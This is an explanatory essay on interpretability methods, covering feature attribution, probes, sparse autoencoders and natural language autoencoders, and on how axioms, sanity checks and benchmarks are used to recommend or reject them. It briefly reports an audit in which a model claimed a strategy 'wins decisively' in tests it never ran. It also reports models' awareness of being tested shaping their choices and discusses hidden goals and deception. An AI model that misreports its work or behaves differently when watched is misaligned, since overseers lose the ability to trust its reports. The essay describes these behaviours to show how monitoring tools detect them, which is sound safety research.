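# How formal axioms, sanity checks and benchmarks shape the interpretability tools that AI safety researchers adopt

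## Explanation methods and the arguments used to recommend them

Interpretability is the study of how to explain what machine-learning models do in terms that people can understand. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose working parts nobody writes by hand. Developers choose a layout and training data, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. The weights do not change after training. The finished network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, by multiplying and adding numbers in a series of layers. The intermediate results, which differ for every input, are called activations.

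A model's developer can print out every weight and activation, but nobody can understand the model by reading a billion numbers. Researchers have therefore built tools that reduce the numbers to something readable. They have no agreed way to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one, so they recommend and reject these tools largely by argument.

### The main families of tools

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) represents the network as a function F that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score between 0 and 1. An attribution is then a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The definition includes a baseline because attributing an outcome to a cause requires comparing what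 happened with what would have happened without that cause. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image. An image's attributions can be drawn as a heat map over its pixels, called a saliency map. The simplest attributions use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Two well-known alternatives are Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

Attribution connects inputs to outputs and skips what happens in between. The other families look at the in-between.

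A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it.

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations rather than read them. A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each activation in some layer. The researcher adds it to the activations while the model runs to push the output toward, for example, politeness or refusal. Researchers often compute the vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces part of this idea to the word vectors of the early 2010s, which people added and subtracted to solve analogies.

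A circuit is a group of components that together reproduce the model's performance on some narrow task. The standard example is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) locate an earlier "A", while others attend to what came after it. This kind of explanation identifies components and describes each one's role in a causal chain.

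Individual neurons often make poor units of explanation because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these features. It is trained to reconstruct the model's activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will mean one thing.

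*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts work on model internals by its starting point. Some researchers use SAEs or look for circuits to break the network into parts, then ask what each part does. Others choose a concept first and use probes to search for where the network represents it. The first approach can in principle turn up something nobody thought to look for, but the researcher then has the difficult job of working out what the discovered parts mean.

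A newer tool uses a language model for that job. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation into a passage of plain English and a second to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. A good match suggests that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but some of its sentences may still be wrong.

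### Why a bad-looking explanation is hard to diagnose

When a network correctly identifies a cabbage butterfly in a photograph, the saliency map may highlight both the butterfly and the leaf it is sitting on. The method may have assigned importance to irrelevant pixels, or the network may rely on leaves, in which case the map is accurate and shows a reliance that the network's owner might not want.

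The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who use it to criticize a popular way of scoring saliency maps, in which people draw a box around the object and a method does well if most of its attribution falls inside. On the butterfly image, that score would penalize a method for correctly attributing the prediction to the leaf. Another popular test randomizes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score drops. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that "every empirical evaluation technique we could think of" failed to distinguish errors caused by the altered data from those caused by the model or the attribution method. Two years later, *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) still described the "non-identifiability" of the source of error as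 a central impediment to designing attribution methods.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that faithfulness is hard to check because humans cannot access the model's logic. Anyone who already had a true account of that logic to check against would not need the explanation. The paper also stresses that a false but convincing explanation creates unwarranted confidence in the model.

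The difficulty remains when a method looks inside the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many badly controlled probing experiments appeared to extract more information from random embeddings (untrained vectors) than from trained ones. In such cases, the probe's success is due more to the probe than to the network. The newest tools have the same problem. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls certain explanations "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody has ground truth for the underlying computation.

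Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and self-selected, but the complaint is unsurprising. Researchers can sometimes get around the problem with a known-answer test, which tries a method on a model whose workings they have planted or otherwise know. They then have to argue that success on that model carries over to models whose workings they don't know.

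### Two communities with overlapping tools

What counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it, and two fairly distinct groups do most of the wanting.

The explainable-AI (XAI) community grew up around people who use, build or answer for a model, such as loan officers, doctors reading scans, developers hunting bugs and regulators. It typically asks why a model made a particular decision. Madsen and colleagues note that firms already use explanation methods in loan and insurance assessments, mostly on off-the-shelf models not designed to be explainable. Regulators are more prominent in arguments for XAI than in its daily practice. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% wanted to enhance trust, 52.9% wanted to debug a model, and only 8.8% mentioned regulatory compliance.

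AI safety researchers worry that a capable model might have goals it does not reveal, deceive the people testing it, or hold dangerous knowledge that ordinary questioning fails to bring out. Watching outputs is not enough if the model can tailor them to its audience. These researchers prefer mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model through its internal components and their causal roles. Sharkey and colleagues say its aims include monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting what they will do in unseen situations.

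This difference makes tools for safety research harder to validate. A loan officer can at least say whether an explanation helped, but a researcher looking for a hidden goal has no such user to ask. Such goals may also be rare in today's models or absent from them, so when a tool finds nothing, it may have failed or there may have been nothing to find.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, brought the term "mechanistic" into use in 2020, when interpretability mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers and skepticism about those maps was growing. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined the term to set the study of circuits apart from saliency. The work then moved to language models, where computational linguists had been probing activations and analyzing neurons for years. The newcomers often came from outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that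 AI posed an existential risk. They published on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and charities linked to effective altruism gave millions in grants. The established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the label has often reflected who wrote a paper more than what method it used.

Mechanistic interpretability therefore overlaps with other explainability research. Gradient-based attribution, which the label "mechanistic" was meant to exclude, has returned as a tool for mechanistic work. Explainability research has also taken up mechanistic topics. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 into overlapping categories. The most common was concept-based explanation (31%), which they take to include SAEs,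 followed by mechanistic interpretability (19%) and feature attribution and saliency maps (18%). Researchers cross between the two areas as well. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, along with university researchers such as David Bau and Mor Geva, whose earlier work on network components it cites.

### Derivation, elimination and ranking

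When evidence cannot easily settle which tool is right, people argue from what a right tool would have to be like. The arguments mostly take one of these forms, where M is a method:

- Derivation: a good method has properties P; only M has them; use M.
- Elimination: a usable method must pass test T; M fails; drop M.
- Ranking: M scores highest on benchmark B; use M.

A derivation starts from the premise that a good method has properties P, then proves that only method M has them. Once somebody has checked the proof, the premise is the main thing left to dispute. An axiom is one of these properties, stated precisely enough to prove things about. A typical axiom requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two attribution methods disagree, asking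 which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Their argument is useful against the belief that a theorem can settle which method to use, but it gives too little weight to the user's purpose. A method can fail to help someone find a bug, whichever axioms that person prefers.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. The axioms are necessary conditions for a good method, but a method can satisfy all of them and still lack something else it needs. Strictly, the argument shows only that if a good method exists, it is M.

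An argument by elimination requires less. It rejects a method for failing a test, usually a sanity check, which is a minimal requirement such as giving a different output after someone randomizes the model's weights. Researchers can observe whether a method fails, though they may disagree about how different the output must be. The argument depends mainly on the premise that a usable method must pass. That premise can be challenged by asking what the method is for, since a method might fail a test that matters for debugging and still serve some other purpose. A method that passes is not ruled out, but passing gives no further reason to use it.

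The ranking schema looks the most empirical of these arguments, but as written it omits its main premise, that a higher score on B means a better method for the job at hand. The pixel-randomizing test shows how that premise can fail. If the network's scores drop because it has never seen images altered this way, a method can rank first by being good at choosing which pixels to randomize. The top-ranked method is also only the best of those tested, which may all be poor.

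Real papers mix these forms. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on ranking because they distrusted every benchmark they could think of. They eliminated most earlier methods for breaking one of two axioms, then used those axioms to guide the design of a replacement. "Axiomatic rhetoric" here means recommending or rejecting a method by formal properties that any good method is said to need. The word "rhetoric" is used in the sense of persuasion, not as a criticism. A derivation is always axiomatic rhetoric, and an elimination is too when its test is a formal requirement.

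### What counts as adoption

Finding out whether such arguments decide which methods people use requires a measure of adoption. Here, adoption means using a method in research, model audits or safety decisions, not just citing it. There are several ways to measure this, and they may give different results.

Citations are the easiest to count, but they leave out practitioners who never write papers. They also count researchers who ran a method the same as those who attacked it or only listed it under related work. Research attention can be a bad guide to practice. In the study by Moshkovitz and colleagues, feature attribution was a topic of 18% of the papers, yet 70.6% of the survey respondents had used it. The comparison is rough, because the respondents were 34 volunteers and the papers came from three elite conferences, but the gap is wide.

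Software use, measured by downloads or calls to a library, gives a closer view of practice, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the output or did anything differently because of it. It also misses tools that a laboratory keeps in-house. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for exploring model internals, offers natural language autoencoders through a web interface, with code for people who want to train their own. This shows that outsiders can use the tool, but not how many have.

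A laboratory's stated priorities indicate where it means to put its staff and money, but plans change and some announced programs produce little. Priorities also affect other measures, such as citation counts. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole mechanistic community, as when its promising SAE results prompted many follow-up papers. When citations trace back to one company's choice, they are not independent judgments.

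For AI safety, the most telling measure is whether developers use a method to audit models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one such use. An investigator built on Claude went through transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, and used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had said. In one coding session, the model claimed that a strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, but it had run no tests, and the autoencoder's output described the passage as fabricated. Claude sorted such findings into patterns, people reviewed them, and Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

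That counts as adoption, but the measure is limited. It covers only developers who publish their audits. All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version that shipped. And a tool's appearance in an audit does not show that a different reading would have changed the decision to release. In the next card in the series, Anthropic reported that internal readouts tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how far that awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell how much to discount the rest of the audit.

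## Axioms as a reason to choose a method: Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are two of the most common attribution methods, and researchers recommend both because they can be derived from axioms. The mathematics comes from work in economics on how people should split a shared bill. But the two derivations lead to different methods, which can give different attributions for the same prediction.

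### Two axioms that earlier methods broke

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of a test that separated a method's errors from the model's. Axioms avoid this problem because researchers can check them without judging any explanations. They either prove that a method satisfies an axiom for all networks or find a network for which it doesn't.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes two axioms that every attribution method should satisfy. One of them, Sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network's scores for them also differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients break this axiom. An example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. With baseline 0 and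 input x = 2, the score rises by 1 and only x can have caused the change, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input, even if their internal layouts differ. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat-region problem by passing differences between the input and the baseline, instead of gradients, backward through the network layer by layer. The chain rule guarantees that the intermediate steps in computing a gradient do not affect the result. This guarantee does not extend to differences over a finite step, and Sundararajan and colleagues show two small networks that compute the same function but receive different attributions under each method.

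### How Integrated Gradients works

Integrated Gradients keeps the gradients but collects them along the whole route from the baseline to the input, so a flat region at the end cannot hide an earlier rise. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs along a straight line from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points on the line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 of these points. In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score.

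Many other methods satisfy sensitivity and implementation invariance, so Sundararajan and colleagues needed more axioms to single theirs out:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
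- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

A path method does the same calculation as Integrated Gradients but can follow any path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line. Citing a theorem from economics, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry, which would leave Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies all five axioms. They concluded that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method, which no experiment had been able to do.

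### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a jointly produced amount among n players. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S produces. The players join one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the change in the total when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

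The sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

To explain a prediction, the features are treated as the players, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so someone has to choose a value function that defines what "known" means. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), proposed by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, defines v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average prediction over inputs that match the explained input on the features in S. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) studies this version alongside Baseline Shapley, a simpler one that sets the absent features to their values in a baseline input.

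The usual argument for Shapley values is a classical theorem that no other way of dividing credit among features satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, describe an axiom as a "self-evident" property and recommend Shapley values on these grounds. They also concede that exact calculation is feasible only for fewer than about 20 to 25 features. An image has thousands of pixels, so in practice people use approximations.

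### One function, two answers

For some models, the choice of method makes no difference. Ancona and colleagues prove that on a linear model with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two cruder methods all produce exact Shapley values. Their results differ when features interact.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and an attribution method has to divide that increase between the two features. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so the output equals x₁ and does not respond to x₂. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and x₂ gets all the credit, while in the other order x₁ gets it all.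 The average is (½, ½).

Both answers satisfy completeness, and both methods satisfy dummy, linearity and symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other." Their theorem avoids the conflict only because it compares methods that use a single path, while the Shapley value averages over n! paths. They also give two good reasons for preferring Integrated Gradients that are practical rather than axiomatic. It needs far fewer runs of the network, and it does not build unnatural inputs that mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline.

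Further examples do not settle the matter, because an advocate of either Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value can find a reasonable-sounding property that the other lacks. Ancona and colleagues add an axiom of continuity, which requires nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical attributions. Integrated Gradients violates it on the min function, where the attribution is (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) but (0, 1) at (1.01, 1). The Shapley value gives equal shares at both points. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with baseline 0 and both features equal to 2. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, which they find more equitable.

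Such disagreements also occur outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Axioms made for sharing costs

These axioms come from an economic problem in which F is the cost of a project, xᵢ is what participant i demands from it, and the attributions are what each participant pays. Completeness is hard to reject in this setting because the payments must cover the whole cost. The baseline is just as natural, since it is the case where nobody demands anything.

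Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness mainly for models whose score is used as a number, such as one that sets insurance premiums. A customer might reasonably ask what each part of the premium is for. When somebody only wants to see which pixels mattered most for the label "butterfly," it is less clear why the attributions must add up to a particular total. Linearity is easier to justify than it might seem, because some models are sums. A random forest averages many decision trees, and it would be odd if its attributions were not the average of theirs. The dummy axiom carries over to explanations most easily, because a feature that the model ignores should not get credit for the prediction.

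Implementation invariance is more contentious for AI safety. A cost-sharing problem has only a cost function, but a network also has an implementation, which mechanistic interpretability studies. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss Deep SHAP, a variant that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of 0. If it multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives shares of ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this dependence on the order of multiplication a defect, and it is one for someone auditing a loan decision. But a researcher who wants to know how the network reaches its answer needs to see such differences, and a method that satisfies implementation invariance can't show them.

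Integrated Gradients corresponds to a solution for games with infinitely many players, each of whom has a negligible effect. Ancona and colleagues also find it unclear how well that assumption fits a model with a limited number of features, some of which may have large effects.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Even someone who accepts every axiom needs the proofs to be right, and several were not.

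Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found that the straight line is not the only path that satisfies the symmetry axiom. The axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Otherwise the path can bend, and they constructed one that does. They also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which assumed only that the network's function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under a stronger condition suited to common networks, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere along the path. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) exists nowhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated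 Gradients is undefined for that path.

The claim that only path methods satisfy the other axioms is also false. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the error to the borrowed theorem, which assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A network's score can fall as a feature increases, so negative attributions must be allowed, which also admits methods whose paths double back on themselves. For example, take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and let the path go once around the unit square counterclockwise before it continues along the bottom edge and up the right-hand edge. The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to the change in output, 1. The method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but it gives x₁ a negative share even though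 raising x₁ never lowers the output on this square.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of paths along which no feature reverses direction. This result is correct, but it no longer gives a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value, which is also such an average.

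Researchers need more specific axioms to single out one method. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed two lists of axioms that both contain linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, which means, for example, that switching a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its attribution. Adding demand monotonicity was supposed to single out Baseline Shapley, and adding proportionality was supposed to single out Integrated Gradients. Demand monotonicity requires that if the function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1). With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second,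 which matches their 5 to 1 ratio, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, which are not proportional to the features' values.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same kind of error in this argument for Integrated Gradients, and non-decreasing positivity fixes it too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved the repaired version and several alternatives. In one, affine scale invariance and symmetry together do pick out the straight line among single paths that never double back. They admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It suits investors who put different sums into the same fund, but a pixel's brightness doesn't measure a contribution of that kind.

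SHAP's own proof had a different flaw. Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that their other axioms made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample with the product x₁x₂x₃, explained at an input where all three features equal 1, although they are almost always 0 in the data. A method that always adds the features in the same order gives nearly all the credit to whichever comes last, yet it satisfies every axiom except symmetry. Restoring the symmetry axiom solves the problem.

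These corrections weaken the claim that anyone who accepts a few obvious principles must arrive at the same method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who did much of the work on the corrections, think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. The corrections did not change any saliency maps, and Lerma and Lucas even advise users to keep the straight-line path because it is the simplest one that works.

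### The choice of baseline and value function

Even when a uniqueness theorem is valid, the user of the method still has to make choices that affect the result. Integrated Gradients multiplies each attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and a chosen baseline. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so a network that recognizes a blackbird by its black feathers appears not to use them. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that an image of random noise signals the absence of objects as well as a black one does, and noted that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. The axioms were supposed to rule out errors caused by the method itself, such as ignoring the black feathers, but Integrated Gradients satisfies them with any of these baselines.

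For Shapley values, the choice of value function, v, matters even more. The classical theorem is about v, and the model affects the result only through how someone defines v. Sundararajan and Najmi show what can go wrong with a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. In their data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, except for one rare case in which both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Because x = 5 identifies the rare case just as well as y = 5 does, SHAP's conditional expectation gives each feature a credit of about 11.25, whereas Baseline Shapley gives x none.

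Both calculations satisfy the axioms, but SHAP's satisfies the dummy axiom only with respect to v, in which x matters, and not with respect to the model, which doesn't use x. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. When conditional expectations were estimated from the training data, the seven unused features also received credit. One was the patient's sex, so an auditor might have wrongly concluded that the model relied on it.

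SHAP's defenders can fairly reply that x does carry information about the prediction, which some users want to know, but this is a different question from what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey note that features must be independent, which they rarely are, for the conditional value function to agree with one that replaces absent features with reference values. Being able to choose the baseline can also be an advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

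### What a user can conclude from an attribution

Suppose a model uses a single feature and computes f(x) = x(3 − x), with baseline 0. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to be f(x) − f(0). Adding features that the model ignores does not change this attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and dummy fix the attributions for any function of one feature.

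| x | Attribution | Slope of f at x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |

A user who sees +2 at x = 2 might conclude that raising x would raise the score, but doing so would lower it. At x = 3, the attribution of 0 suggests that x does not matter, although the score is more sensitive to x there than at either of the other points. People do read attributions this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

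They prove that the problem is general by treating the user as someone running a statistical test. The user wants to know how the model responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value, and has two hypotheses, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls." The user sees only the attributions and applies any rule to choose between the hypotheses. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom) is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are measured on the least favorable model that fits the hypothesis. A coin flip scores ½ on each. Always rejecting scores 0 and 1. Either way the total is 1, and the theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

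specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule guarantees better results than guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to match either hypothesis inside that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the slope.

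In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behavior and any number, they can construct a model that behaves that way near the input and has that number as its attribution. This is possible because completeness ties the attribution to the model's output far away at the baseline. For example, the functions x(3 − x) and x both have an attribution of 2 at x = 2, but the first is falling there and the second is rising, so no rule that uses only the attribution can tell them apart.

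Plain gradients do better here, although Sundararajan and colleagues rejected them for breaking sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that over a small enough range, the gradient shows perfectly whether the model responds to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still fail. The sensitivity axiom concerns a comparison with a distant baseline, but many users are asking about small changes.

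This theorem concerns what a user can learn from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Other researchers often misreport it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for developing an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear in the traditional sense. The paper thus treats as drawbacks the axioms that were originally used to justify choosing a method. This reasoning has a similar weakness to the original use of the axioms, because escaping the theorem's conditions removes one proof of failure without showing that the new method answers the user's question.

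### Correlated features

A newer impossibility result applies to methods whether or not they satisfy these axioms. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, not explanations of single predictions. They want a ranking to be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. This sense of completeness is unrelated to attributions adding up.

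They prove that no ranking has all three properties when features are correlated closely enough to substitute for each other. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information about a borrower. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can satisfy both requirements only by declaring a tie, which gives up completeness. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

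In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties between features that the data cannot separate. This is reasonable for a credit model that trains in seconds, but training a large language model 25 times to stabilize a ranking is impractical.

The seriousness of the result depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If two models rely on different features, their correct explanations should differ, and Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP computes the right values for each model. The result is a problem when someone uses one model's ranking to make a claim about borrowers in general, or when a lender's stated reason for refusing a loan depends on a random seed.

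### Replies on behalf of the axioms

One objection to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is that it concerns the worst case. It shows that some pairs of models will defeat any rule, but real training might rarely produce them. The researchers describe their criterion as worst-case, and point out that ordinary statistical tests must also hold for every possibility that a hypothesis allows. They also prove an average-case result for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. With suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

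Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to answer two questions: whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the score, and whether the score responds to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by varying the feature and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments answer the objection that these failures occur only in the worst case, at least for these questions, but they do not show that completeness and linearity cause the failures on images. For questions this specific, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead of using attribution.

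A better reply is that complete methods were not designed to answer the question these tests are based on. At x = 3, the attribution of 0 for x(3 − x) correctly gives how far the score has moved from its baseline value. A customer who asks why a premium is $200 above the standard rate wants an account of the $200, and completeness guarantees one. This defense works, but it means that the axioms describe what is needed to answer one kind of question, rather than what any good attribution must do.

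Sarpong and Commey defend axioms on this more modest basis, as specifications. They argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and they trace the differences between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path, the way inputs are perturbed, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. For example, the disagreement over min(x₁, x₂) comes from the choice of path, and the one over y² comes from the choice of value function. The same analysis can also show that an apparent disagreement has no substance. One version of DeepLIFT, for instance, converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps between the baseline and the input become small. Experiments on a few datasets could suggest this relationship but not establish it.

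Taimeskhanov and Garreau would drop most of the axioms. They consider completeness and dummy too restrictive because, together with linearity, these axioms force every method to resemble the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, at least for models that are close to linear. They keep only linearity and start from the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Once someone chooses how to compute attributions for these models, linearity and a continuity condition extend that choice to complicated models. Different initial choices reproduce several existing methods. This organizes the field cleanly, but the initial choice is also an assumption, and people can disagree about it just as they disagree about proportionality.

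The defense of axioms as specifications is partly convincing, because axioms let people who disagree state precisely what they disagree about, which heat maps alone do not. But a specification helps only if it includes what the user needs. A bank that wants to tell an applicant whether to raise or lower some figure has to know how the model would respond to that change, and none of the six axioms requires an attribution to show this.

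## Randomization tests as a reason to reject a method

Researchers can criticize an attribution method without knowing the correct explanation, either by using axioms or by deliberately damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changes. If a network has lost everything it learned and its saliency map still looks the same, the map was not showing what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests and used them to argue that some popular methods are unfit for tasks such as debugging.

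### The two tests

In the first test, the researchers computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked toward the input, leaving each layer random as they moved to the next, until every layer was random. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others as trained, to show which layers a method depends on.

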